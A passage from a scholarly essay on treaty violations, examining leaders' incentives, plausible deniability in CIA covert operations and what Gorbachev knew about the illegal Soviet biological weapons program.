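The result reverses if the gain comes early and the penalty late, because people with longer horizons give more weight to distant penalties as well as distant gains. Suppose a violation brings a gain of 20 at once and a certain penalty of 100 in year ten. The leader has only an 11% chance (0.80¹⁰) of still being in office then, so he expects to lose 11 and is tempted to violate. The organization has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of still being there, so it expects to lose 82 and opposes the violation. A president who wants a quick success before an election might therefore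 meet resistance from career officers who will have to live with the sanctions.

The result in the first case depends on who is deciding. A leader with a 93% yearly chance of staying would narrowly choose to continue the program (29 against 28), and Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union for eighteen years, may have felt at least that secure. The 98% chance applies to an institution, but the people who run it retire, move or fall out of favour. A laboratory director with a 90% yearly chance of staying stops if he bears the full penalty (21 against 25) and continues if he bears 30 (21 against 7). For individual officials, being shielded from blame can matter as much as a long career. The calculation also assumes that decision-makers don't care what happens after they leave. A leader who worries about his country or his reputation would count later penalties too.

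### Why organizations may not want the violation

Organizations also avoid risk, as Allison emphasized. Their managers like agreed budgets and settled relations with other agencies, and a secret treaty violation threatens both. This is a good reason to doubt that many organizations would start a banned program without being asked. It is a weaker reason to expect them to end one, because the staff of an established program face more uncertainty from closing it than from continuing it.

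Rival organizations may take funds from a banned program as well as report it. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet germ-weapons program of the late 1960s was small compared with the nuclear, missile and conventional programs, and its advocates had little influence on high-level decisions. But rivalry can also delay information the leader needs. In October 1962, the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly over Cuba, while the State Department pressed for less risky methods. Ten days passed between the decision to make the flight and the mission that photographed the missiles, and the president got his information later because each agency was defending its own responsibilities.

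An organization may dislike the banned weapon. The Soviet defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the 1972 expansion, and its laboratories partly kept to older methods of selecting strains. Zilinskas reports that most of the ministry's highest officials had come to think nuclear weapons far superior, and that one faction considered the germ-weapons program ineffective. Smirnov had to overcome these colleagues' opposition, and Ovchinnikov's scientific standing probably helped him do it. This evidence counts against any account in which "the military" forced germ weapons on the political leadership. Leitenberg describes a small circle drawn from several bodies, which fits Sagan's explanation based on coalitions better than Allison's based on routines.

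An organization's goals can also change with its head. Bhabha's successor at India's Atomic Energy Commission, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and halted the preparations that Bhabha had persuaded Shastri to approve. After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists at the commission began lobbying for a test again. The commission's budget and expertise had given some of its staff a lasting reason to want the bomb, but Sarabhai's appointment was enough to stop the work for several years. Leaders who choose an organization's head therefore have more power over it than the time-horizon calculation suggests.

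Treaties can also create officials who want their state to comply. Sagan argues that NPT negotiations and review conferences produce a group in foreign and defence ministries whose careers depend on the treaty, and that international inspections give a state's own nuclear officials a reason to prevent unregulated work. The BWC has no inspectors, so such officials have less leverage under it. In January 1990, for example, the Soviet defence ministry easily overruled the foreign ministry's attempt at a little openness.

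The organizations may also have been pushing for something their leader wanted. Brezhnev faced opposition at home in the early 1970s for improving relations with the United States. Zilinskas suggests that he may have welcomed a large secret weapons program as proof to his critics that he still sought military superiority. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff planner, recalled that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and let the defence minister decide what forces the country needed. Danilevich's career gave him reason to present military influence as something the politicians had handed over. If he was right, however, the officers who ran the program did not need to deceive Brezhnev about its details, because he was unlikely to ask.

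## The view that leaders avoid knowing or cannot check

The third explanation is that a violation lasts because the leader who could stop it lacks the facts, either by choice or because he cannot supervise his officials. Brezhnev, for example, may have left military questions to his defence minister because they bored him, or because he found it useful not to know the answers.

### Plausible deniability

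In June 1948 the US National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, issued NSC 10/2, a directive on covert operations. As quoted in the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, it required the CIA to plan these operations so that outsiders could not see American responsibility and so that, if one came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". Such operations included propaganda, sabotage and help for underground resistance movements, according to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*. The National Security Council kept the same wording in NSC 5412/2, which governed covert operations from 1955 to 1970.

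The definition concerned foreign governments and other outsiders, and it did not direct the CIA to keep anything from the president. But in *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), the Church Committee, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, concluded that in practice officials had begun telling their superiors less so that the superiors could deny knowledge of operations. The Special Group, a group of senior officials, approved covert operations, and its chairman usually decided which ones the president needed to consider. The committee described the group as a "circuit breaker" that kept covert action out of the Oval Office.

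*Church Committee Created*, a Senate historical note, reports that the committee conducted 800 interviews, held 271 hearings, and found that the CIA had kept shellfish toxin against a presidential order. The senators also established that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965 and Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first premier, in 1960. Castro survived, and Congolese enemies killed Lumumba. But the senators could not establish whether a president had approved the plots and successfully hidden his approval, or the CIA had acted without it.

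Although the plots broke no arms treaty, they matter here because the officials involved each had to explain why they had believed that someone else had given permission.

### How an act can go ahead without an order

The Castro plots began with vague instructions. Senior officials under Eisenhower and Kennedy pressed the CIA to "get rid of" Castro. Richard Helms, who ran the agency's clandestine service from 1962, testified that nobody had limited the means, and he took the words to cover killing. John McCone, the CIA's director from late 1961, wrote in 1967 that such phrases had meant replacing Cuba's government. Both men had reason to remember it that way, because Helms's account meant that the plots were authorized and McCone's meant that he had not authorized them. *Findings and Conclusions*, the closing chapter of the Church Committee's report, suggests that people trained in covert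 work heard an order to kill where others did not. The senators admitted that this explanation is incomplete, because two officials without that training understood remarks about Lumumba in the same way.

The officials then reported back in hints. Richard Bissell, Helms's predecessor, said that he and a colleague had told the director, Allen Dulles, "circumlocutiously" about a plan to have gangsters kill Castro. The CIA had already offered money for the killing. Bissell assumed that Dulles had told Eisenhower and Kennedy the same way, but the senators thought there was too little evidence to accept this. They also pointed out that the method defeats itself, because a president has to understand the hint well enough to approve the plan but not so well that he can't deny it later, and if he misses the hint he has approved nothing.

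William Harvey took over the gangster plot but did not tell McCone, who had replaced Dulles as director, because he believed that Dulles's approval still held. Harvey also testified that it would have been premature to tell McCone in April 1962 and too late in August, when Harvey had decided to end the operation. Helms told McCone only in August 1963, and implied that the plot had ended before McCone became director. The Church Committee called this "floating" authority, a permission that passes from one administration to the next without anyone renewing it.

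Finally, leaders did not ask questions. In February 1961 Bissell sent President Kennedy a memorandum about dissidents in the Dominican Republic who wanted to overthrow the dictator Rafael Trujillo. He wrote that their "plan of action" required explosives and remote-control detonators, but he did not mention that they intended to kill Trujillo, which he knew. The senators found no record that any reader asked what the explosives were for. Kennedy knew of the intention by early May, and on the day before the killing he cabled that the United States could not condone assassination as a matter of general policy. In the same cable he promised to recognize the dissidents if they succeeded. After Trujillo's death, officials met several times with all the facts available to them, and neither the president nor the Special Group criticized the American role in the killing. The CIA had no written ban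 on assassination until Helms issued one in 1972.

A country could develop a banned weapon in the same way. Suppose a prime minister tells his army that the country must never be defenceless against plague. The army's medical chief starts a vaccine project, which needs live strains. The next medical chief relies on the old approval to build fermenters that can grow enough plague to arm missiles, and the budget paper lists the fermenters as "protective measures". The prime minister reads the paper and asks no questions. He has never ordered a weapon, and every official can point to someone else's approval.

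The American record suggests that leaders did not always choose to remain ignorant. In 1962, the group that oversaw operations against Cuba insisted on seeing plans in what one participant called "nauseating detail", but Harvey, a subordinate, still did not tell it about the gangsters.

### Why a leader might prefer not to ask

A leader might not ask about a violation even if finding out took no effort, as an example with invented numbers shows. He suspects that an agency is violating a treaty and thinks there is a 20% chance that foreigners will expose it. Exposure would do him 100 units of harm if he had known and 30 if he had not. Ending the violation would mean a fight with his generals, which would certainly do him 40 units of harm. If he does not ask, his expected harm is 6 units. If he asks and confirms the violation, it is 20 units if he lets it continue and 40 if he ends it.

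| What the leader does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not ask | 0.20 × 30 = 6 |
| Asks and lets it continue | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |
| Asks and stops it | 40 |

He does best by not asking. He would ask and act only if he valued ending the violation itself at more than 34, perhaps because he believed in the treaty or feared the weapon. If the public punished ignorant and informed leaders equally, he would also lose 20 by not asking, so he would gain nothing by staying ignorant. But he would still have no reason to stop the violation, because he would lose 40 by stopping it.

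The Church Committee wanted to hold presidents to roughly this standard, writing that they should have known of the plots whether or not they did. International law holds states to a similar standard when their officials' misconduct recurs.

### The managerial view

Leaders can also be ignorant without choosing to be. The managerial school of compliance scholars argues that states break treaties mostly through confusion and weakness. Its best-known statement, *On Compliance* by the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes (1993), assumes that states tend to keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can test this statistically, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption as useful to people who want to improve compliance.

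Their reasons for finding it plausible mostly concern how governments work. Officials have too little time to reconsider every obligation, so they follow the existing rule. Before a state signs a treaty, its ministries spend months or years arguing over the terms, and the result usually reflects what most of them can accept. Officials also feel bound by law, as other people do.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, criticize the managerial school but summarize its account of noncompliance fairly. In that account, states fail to comply because treaties are ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to carry them out, or because social and economic conditions change in ways that governments cannot control. A government that cannot supervise its own laboratories has a capacity problem. The school recommends clarifying the rules,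 offering technical and financial help and making conduct easier to observe. It makes little use of sanctions, because they are costly and meant for deliberate cheating, which it thinks is usually not the cause of noncompliance.

Chayes and Chayes draw on the same theory of organizations as Allison but reach nearly the opposite forecast. Allison expected a banned program's routines to survive the signing of the ban, while they expect the treaty to become one of the rules that staff follow, so that anyone who proposes an outright violation has to win over sceptical colleagues. Which forecast is right depends on whether the treaty reaches the people doing the work. A lawyer in an open ministry can object to a proposed violation, but in a compartmented program the violation is already a laboratory's established routine, and the lawyer doesn't know the laboratory exists.

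Chayes and Chayes add that officials who dislike a treaty usually argue about what its words mean. The BWC, which does not ban research, leaves plenty of room for such arguments. But ambiguity cannot explain Biopreparat's civilian disguise, because people who sincerely misread a rule don't need a cover story.

### Shallow and deep treaties

Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties, but argue that this may be because states avoid agreements that would be hard to keep. They imagine a school-board member who wants to show that rehearsals are a waste of money. She compares the number of mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, with those in a district that has not, and finds no difference. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

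They call a treaty deep to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, including how much the countries value the future, but deeper agreements need heavier penalties whenever each side would gain by cheating alone, not only for tariffs.

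Arms control before the late 1980s fits this account. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second allowed total warheads to grow by 50–70%. Good compliance with such limits is little evidence of whether states would keep a treaty that disarmed them. The later START treaty cut warheads by about 40% without provisions for punishment, so it looks like a counterexample. Downs and colleagues reply that the political system that would have built the extra weapons had ceased to exist. This reply is reasonable for START, signed in July 1991, but weaker for the 1987 treaty that eliminated both sides' intermediate-range missiles, because the Soviet state was still intact then.

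Downs and colleagues also dispute that violations are usually innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set demanding limits on warships, and its members broke them repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers came out about 3,000 tons over the limit of 33,000. The historians they cite found that much of this was deliberate. However, Downs and colleagues' model treats each state as a single player, so it cannot show whether a cabinet or a navy's designers did the cheating.

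A treaty can also be deep for one member and shallow for another. The BWC required little of the United States, which had already ended its offensive program, but it required the Soviet Union to abandon one that its leaders had just decided to expand, with no credible penalty for refusing. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, such a treaty was likely to fail. Within a state, too, a president may lose very little by giving up one weapon among many, while the directorate that makes it loses its reason to exist. Deep cuts therefore make it harder for a leader to control his officials just when other states are relying on that control.

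### Telling chosen ignorance from real ignorance

A leader who directs a violation needs to know about it, and one whose organization is defying him has reason to find out. Only a leader who prefers not to know will stay uninformed when a single question would settle the matter. He will also do little to punish those responsible, because an inquiry might reveal that he failed to ask.

The files have the same gap whether leaders avoided knowing or could not check, as the Church Committee found with the Castro plots. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the CIA also withheld from the committee records of $35,000 in "hush money" it had paid to the killers of General René Schneider, the Chilean army commander who died in a 1970 kidnapping attempt. These records concern a cover-up and do not show who authorized what, but senators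 who never saw them could not know what else was missing.

Some kinds of evidence can still help, if the innocent explanations can be excluded.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|
| A warning reached the leader and he did not follow it up | The warning was vague, or came from a source with a poor record |
| The leader closed an investigation early | The leads had run out, or the inquiry threatened unrelated secrets |
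| The leader asked not to see a file | He was overloaded, or his lawyers had told him to stay out of a pending case |

On the scale used here, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, tolerated the CIA's secret operation against Castro in 1961, and officials deceived him about it in 1962. In May 1961 he received information that the CIA was using the gangster Sam Giancana in secret efforts against Castro. The Church Committee found no evidence that he asked what the efforts were, and called this a dereliction of duty. A year later CIA officers told him that the agency had tried to have Castro killed but had stopped, although one of them knew that the operation was continuing. By their account, he complained that they had not consulted him but did not forbid future attempts.

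Investigations that close early are harder to interpret, because leaders may have motives other than avoiding knowledge. Musharraf's government, for instance, may have closed the Khan case to protect Chinese secrets. A leader's request not to see a file would be the clearest sign of chosen ignorance, but probably also the rarest in archives, because a leader who wants deniability will make the request aloud. Historians may have more success looking for standing arrangements, such as instructions to an aide about what to hold back.

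Several neglected warnings are better evidence than one that a leader is avoiding a subject. Suppose a leader who honestly does not understand the problem fails to follow up half the warnings he receives, and a leader who is avoiding it fails to follow up 90%. Starting from even odds, one neglected warning raises the chance that he is avoiding it to 64%, and four raise it to 91%. This holds only if the warnings reached him separately. If one aide summarized all four in a single misleading paragraph, they count as one warning, and the aide is the person to investigate.

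## What Gorbachev knew about the Soviet biological weapons program

Mikhail Gorbachev is hard to classify as either a leader who avoided knowledge or one who could not get it. The illegal Soviet biological weapons program ran throughout his time in power, from March 1985 until the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Historians disagree about when he learned of it and how much his officials told him.

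### The program he inherited

The program began long before any treaty forbade it. In 1928 Yakov Fishman, head of the army's chemical warfare agency, reported that germ weapons were feasible. According to Zilinskas, the Revolutionary Military Council responded with a secret decree ordering both offensive and defensive work. In 1937 a deputy director of the main institute unknowingly infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow to report on a vaccine, and infected two people there. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres away. The next year Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to answer gas or germ attacks in kind. The civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. Soviet leaders were already hiding the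 program in the 1930s, when international law banned only the use of germ weapons.

The program became illegal in March 1975, when the BWC entered into force. Leitenberg dates the expansion to the end of 1971, a little over three months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty. Zilinskas puts the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971. Either way, the leadership agreed to the expansion while its negotiators were still working on the ban. The new program was to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses hardier, more virulent and able to defeat vaccines and antibiotics.

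By the 1980s four bodies shared the program. The Fifteenth Directorate ran the armed forces' institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. Biopreparat ran laboratories and factories under civilian cover. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, puts its staff at 25,000 and its budget at 100 million roubles a year. The agriculture ministry worked on diseases of livestock and crops under the code name Ekology, and the health ministry had its own facilities. The VPK oversaw all of them, from plant construction to the finished weapon. Scientists tested the weapons on tethered animals on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

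Most of the production capacity stood idle in peacetime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants that could together have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Hoffman (2011), in a lecture at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tons of anthrax in eight months. The stocks in 1990 still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified, although the military had by then tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. An official could therefore truthfully tell a leader that the army was destroying its stocks, even though the country kept almost all of its ability to make more.

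Brezhnev had let the Fifteenth Directorate choose Biopreparat's budget, research and staff, according to Alibek. Within a few years of Gorbachev taking office, his government loosened the army's control by placing Biopreparat in a new ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. The minister was Valery Bykov, and his deputy was his old rival General Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat. Alibek believes that officials in the VPK and the Fifteenth Directorate supported Alibek's own transfer to Moscow in 1987 because they wanted leverage over Kalinin. Gorbachev may not have known that the reorganization involved a weapons program, since on paper Biopreparat made medicines and belonged in a medical ministry.

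### What the staff were allowed to know

The program's managers gave their employees one of three accounts of the work. They told most staff, and the people who lived nearby, that the institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. They told employees with more access that the work was to develop defences against germ attack. Only the third group knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, that group was 30 of the 4,200 staff, or 0.7%. Two KGB departments in each institute guarded the records, including the production recipes, and handled all communications.

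These figures include only people with clearances, but many others could guess the work's purpose. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the program, remarked that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could fail to see it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, told Urban that nobody had ever directly explained the institute's purpose to him and that he worked it out from top-secret documents. He also said he learned that the work broke a treaty only after he had left the country. He had a motive to say this, since it helped explain why he had stayed so long. But *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported the BWC's entry into force without printing its first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons.

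Top officials also used a code for the program in Central Committee papers, "special problems", which a busy Politburo member could pass over without learning anything. But anyone who discussed whether to destroy the stocks would have had to know what they were.

### The Katayev papers and the plan of 1986

Much of what outsiders know about decisions at this level comes from the files of Vitaly Katayev. He designed missiles until 1974, then joined the Central Committee department that supervised the defence industry, where he rose to deputy head. In 1990 he moved to Gorbachev's presidential staff. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired 20 boxes of his papers in 2002 (Porfirenko 2007, *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*). They include official letters, draft resolutions and Katayev's notes of meetings. He wrote the notes for his own use, so he had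 little reason to disguise anything in them. But he worked on the defence side of the government, so a document missing from his papers may never have reached him.

The earliest relevant entries date from November 1986, twenty months after Gorbachev took office, when, according to Leitenberg, the Politburo discussed the "special problems". Negotiators in Geneva were then working on a chemical weapons ban, and Soviet officials expected foreign inspectors to visit their plants one day. The resulting plan was to destroy the germ weapon stocks and the lines that filled the bombs but keep the rest of the program. Research continued, and officials expected production to go on until mid-1991.

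The plan allowed 18 months, which would have ended in about May 1988. The defence ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly asked for extensions, into 1990. Leitenberg concludes that destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, roughly a year and a half after it should have finished. The requests suggest tolerance by political leaders rather than defiance by officers. Officers who ask for more time are still treating the deadline as binding, and somebody above them kept extending it.

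Since Gorbachev chaired the Politburo, these discussions are the best evidence that he knew of the program well before 1990. They are not proof, because smaller bodies handled much of arms policy. Porfirenko describes a Politburo commission and, below it, a working group known as the Five, which brought together the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the VPK and the Central Committee's departments. A commission could settle a question and send the full Politburo a short text to approve, under a heading that did not reveal the subject.

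In a note from 27 July 1989, Katayev recorded Kalinin telling such a commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. Kalinin put the cost at $2,000 for conventional arms, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological. Nobody who heard this could have still believed that Biopreparat only made medicines. Kalinin was still promoting the program to politicians more than two and a half years after they had decided to destroy its stocks.

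### Pasechnik's defection and the Foreign Ministry's retreat

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989, during a business trip to Britain. His institute had studied how to spread germs through the air and had worked on tularaemia, a debilitating fever, from 1983 to 1985 and then on plague. He told Urban that he defected because the work disgusted him. He doubted that plague shells would be much use in battle, since the fighting would end before anyone fell ill, but he thought that plague bombs could kill about half the people in a city of 100,000. British officials shared his account with the Americans. Until then, Western governments had suspected the Soviet program largely because of a 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed it on tainted meat.

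Soviet officials understood what Pasechnik could reveal and began to prepare their answers. Hoffman describes a reference note on Sverdlovsk dated 19 December 1989. Its writer recorded that officials had decided in a high-level discussion to keep to the story of natural causes, but he also hinted that the military compound near the affected district might have been involved. The officials chose to repeat an account that at least some of them doubted.

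The Foreign Ministry's draft resolution of 5 January 1990 proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, replied on 10 January that there had been no accident at the compound. He added that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. That objection would hold whether or not the statements were true. The next day Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, called his own ministry's text "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and withdrew it. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, then complained that Karpov had had "no right to disclose" the information, although he had circulated it only within his own government.

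None of the January papers is addressed to Gorbachev. But the Foreign Ministry backed down in the quarrel, and its head, Eduard Shevardnadze, was Gorbachev's closest ally in foreign affairs, so it is hard to believe that Gorbachev heard nothing about it. The surviving papers do not show whether he did.

### The démarche and Zaikov's letter

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, to Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy. They told him that their governments had information about a large secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg's testimony puts the démarche in mid-March, but the documents better support the May date. Porfirenko lists a record of the meeting with the two ambassadors under 14 May, and the Kremlin reacted immediately afterward.

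On 15 May Zaikov, the Politburo member for military industry, sent Gorbachev and Shevardnadze a three-page letter that Gorbachev had requested. He told them that by 1985 the defence ministry had twelve germ formulations and the means of using them, and that the United States was doing such work too. Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to their president. Zaikov can hardly have researched the subject in a day, so he was probably drawing on answers that officials had prepared after Pasechnik's defection. He may also have chosen 1985 out of tact, because it allowed Gorbachev to regard the weapons as his predecessors' work.

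The letter was selective, but after it Gorbachev knew the program existed. He could still be wrong about how much of it survived and whether anyone was closing it.

The people who could have corrected Gorbachev had either written to him or worked beside the man who had. Perhaps four men had a full view of the program: Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. The other three also helped write Gorbachev's instructions for diplomacy. On 16 May the Politburo (1990) approved directives for talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state, based on a note from Zaikov, Kryuchkov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and others dated the day before.

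### What the Soviet leaders told the West

Baker raised the matter with Shevardnadze on 17 May, in a car on the way to the monastery at Zagorsk, and handed him a short paper on what the Americans knew. Baker recalled that Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. According to Alibek, the army's virus centre stood in a walled compound a few miles from the monastery, and the Soviet Union had built its first smallpox weapons factory there in 1947. Zaikov had addressed his letter to Shevardnadze, among others, two days before the car ride, so Shevardnadze was either lying to Baker or had learned little from the letter.

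Gorbachev's replies were evasive. President George Bush raised the program with him privately at Camp David on 2 June. On 8 June the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told him that her government had information about Soviet work on biological weapons. Hoffman quotes his answer: "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." By then Gorbachev had had Zaikov's letter for more than three weeks, whether or not he had read it. If he had taken in what it said about twelve formulations and the means of using them, his answer was dishonest, but he might have come close to believing it if he had accepted an assurance that the weapons belonged to the past and the remaining work was defensive.

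In July Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper. A group of officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write the reply, which Shevardnadze took to his meeting with Baker in Siberia on 1 August. According to an English translation of the talking points, *Biological weapons*, he was to tell Baker that no activity in the Soviet Union breached the convention and that "We have no biological weapons". He was also to say that the country's political leadership had examined the question and told the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance. Either the leadership had given that order and anyone still doing the work was defying it, or the officials in Zaikov's office had made it up to hide the fact that no such order existed.

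The same paper contained real offers. Shevardnadze was to propose visits to any biological facility named in the American memorandum, and to invite American scientists to work at those sites before the end of the year. A law to make individuals criminally responsible for breaches was also under consideration. Offering visits is odd for a government with a secret program, unless its officials were confident of hiding the evidence or expected the worst of it to be gone by then. Both may have been true. The army was destroying stocks and removing the filling machines between 1989 and 1991, so Shevardnadze's statement was probably closer to the truth about finished weapons than about research.

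The first British and American visitors toured Biopreparat's sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. On 15 March Baker told Gorbachev that the Soviet program was colossal, and Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. On 5 April the new British prime minister, John Major, sent Gorbachev a letter with a paper on the program attached. Porfirenko lists a Soviet response to Bush on biological weapons, dated 8 July. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen Western approaches to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze between May 1990 and July 1991. Shevardnadze later hinted in his memoirs at "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and wrote that lying is always unproductive.

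### Four readings of the same man

| Source | Before May 1990 | After May 1990 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | His role is not clear | Knew some details, and officials misled him | Eight Katayev documents from December 1989 to August 1990 |
| Leitenberg | The Politburo discussed the program from November 1986 | Knew of the program, heard lies about it and denied it | Politburo papers and interviews |
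| Urban | Many senior officials must have known | Must have demanded and received explanations | Pasechnik's account and the repeated Western approaches |
| Alibek | Signed the five-year plan for 1986–90 | | His memory of a document he read in 1987 |

The first two readings conflict less than they seem to. Leitenberg says the documents show with absolute certainty that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program, but he is describing the Western approaches of 1990 and 1991, and Hoffman's documents support him for that period. Leitenberg also says that officers habitually lied to Gorbachev. Both claims can be true, because a president may know that a program exists and still hear false reports about its size, whether it is defensive and how fast it is closing. The real dispute is over the years from 1985 to May 1990. For most of that time, one must either infer what Gorbachev knew from the Politburo's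 agenda or rely on Alibek.

Alibek writes that in December 1987 he spent an afternoon in the KGB archive at Biopreparat's headquarters reading a secret five-year plan for Soviet germ weapons development up to 1990, "signed in his characteristic scrawl by Mikhail Gorbachev". The plan provided for a new military plant near Kirov, a virus factory costing 300 million roubles, and a 630-litre reactor at Vector for growing smallpox. Alibek puts the total cost at more than a billion dollars by the end of the decade. If Alibek remembers correctly, Gorbachev approved an expansion of the program in his first years in office, in a document that dealt with nothing else. Gorbachev could not then have approved it as an unnoticed item in a broader arms plan, though he could have signed the document without reading it.

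There are good reasons to be cautious about Alibek's account. In the chapter that describes the plan, he misdates Gorbachev's arrival in office to March 1986, a year late. He also writes that the Soviet Union could deliver germs by intercontinental missile by the 1970s, and that in 1988 he helped officers plan anthrax warheads for the SS-18. Leitenberg found no evidence that such a warhead ever existed. Zilinskas observes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about high-level decisions, so Alibek is a better witness to the laboratories than to the Politburo. Alibek may also find it easier to live with having helped prepare biological weapons if the order came from the top.

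Some of the details hold up better. Urban's figure of 100 million roubles a year for Biopreparat comes to 500 million over five years, or about $670 million at the exchange rate Alibek uses. Alibek's figure of a billion dollars also covered new factories, so the two are compatible. He does not write as an enemy of Gorbachev, whom he calls the reformer his generation had been waiting for. His one-year error in dating a change of leader does not mean he misremembered the signature, and a plan for 1986 to 1990 would have needed approval at about the time Gorbachev came to power. Alibek's story is plausible, but it rests on his word alone, so it should not be the only evidence that Gorbachev knew.

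### Grading the leaders' involvement

| Period | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, from 1971 | The Central Committee agreed to the expansion | Approved |
| Gorbachev, March 1985 to October 1986 | Alibek's memory of a signature | Approved if Alibek is right, otherwise unknown |
| November 1986 to October 1989 | The Politburo plans to destroy stocks but keep research, and the deadline slips | Probably approved for research, tolerated for the delay |
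| November 1989 to 14 May 1990 | Officials agree to keep up the cover story, with no known paper to Gorbachev | Probably tolerated |
| 15 May 1990 to December 1991 | Zaikov's letter, repeated Western approaches and continued denials | Tolerated, and deceived about the details |

It is too generous to say only that Gorbachev was deceived in his last period. He had an admission from Zaikov and papers from two foreign governments whose agents had no reason to protect the Fifteenth Directorate. If he wanted the truth, he could have compared them. He could also have sent someone he trusted to Biopreparat's main laboratories at Obolensk or Koltsovo, knowing that foreign visitors had already toured them.

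"Defied" does not fit well either, because the order best supported by the documents covered the stocks but not the research. The instructions on compliance that Shevardnadze was to mention to Baker would change this if they were found. For now, the first clear ban on the whole program is Boris Yeltsin's decree of April 1992, issued after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Why he did not close it

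Hoffman lists nine possible explanations, and others have added more. A simple test is to check which years each one could apply to.

Political weakness is the most popular explanation for Gorbachev's failure to end the program, but it cannot explain why the plan of November 1986 spared the research. He was much stronger then, and in 1987 he agreed to give up a whole class of nuclear missiles. Leitenberg points out that later, while the West was pressing him, Gorbachev was dealing with the break-up of the Warsaw Pact, German reunification, food shortages in Moscow, demands for independence in the Baltic republics and Georgia, and Yeltsin's bid for power. By then he had turned for support to hard-liners in the Kremlin, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. A president in that position might well avoid a fight with the defence ministry and the KGB over a program the public did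 not know existed.

It does not fully explain 1991 either. Porfirenko lists an order on a state program to destroy chemical weapons that Gorbachev issued in March 1991, the month of his remark to Baker about fantasy. He could still sign orders against weapons that the generals valued. The difference may be what he could offer them in return. The United States had its own chemical weapons to give up, and missiles and warheads to trade in the nuclear talks. It had abandoned germ weapons in 1969, so Soviet generals who surrendered theirs would have got nothing back, and Gorbachev would have had to admit that his country had been cheating for years.

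Control of Gorbachev's information explains the early years better than the late ones. Before May 1990, everything he heard about the program came through the KGB, the defence ministry and the officials who supervised them. Hoffman's possible explanations include that Gorbachev did not know the full details, that advisers told him the Americans still had a program, and that the military promised a shutdown and did not carry it out. All three fit the slipping deadline and Zaikov's letter. After the démarche, he also heard from the British and the Americans. Their fifteen approaches were not independent evidence, because they all drew heavily on Pasechnik, but Bush, Thatcher, Baker and Major delivered several of them to Gorbachev in person, without going through Kryuchkov's office. He may have distrusted these warnings as the claims of rivals, but that is harder to accept because so far no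 document shows him asking his own government harder questions after the letter of 15 May.

Western governments made it easy for Gorbachev not to admit the program. They told Soviet diplomats that they wanted to settle the matter quietly, without public discussion, and they did not want to weaken a leader who was giving up control of Eastern Europe. Bush seems to have been hesitant in his conversations with Gorbachev, if Soviet records of them are reliable. Denying the program led to an awkward conversation about once a month, while admitting it would have done Gorbachev far more harm. Western caution cannot explain anything he did before May 1990, because the West had little to press him with until Pasechnik defected.

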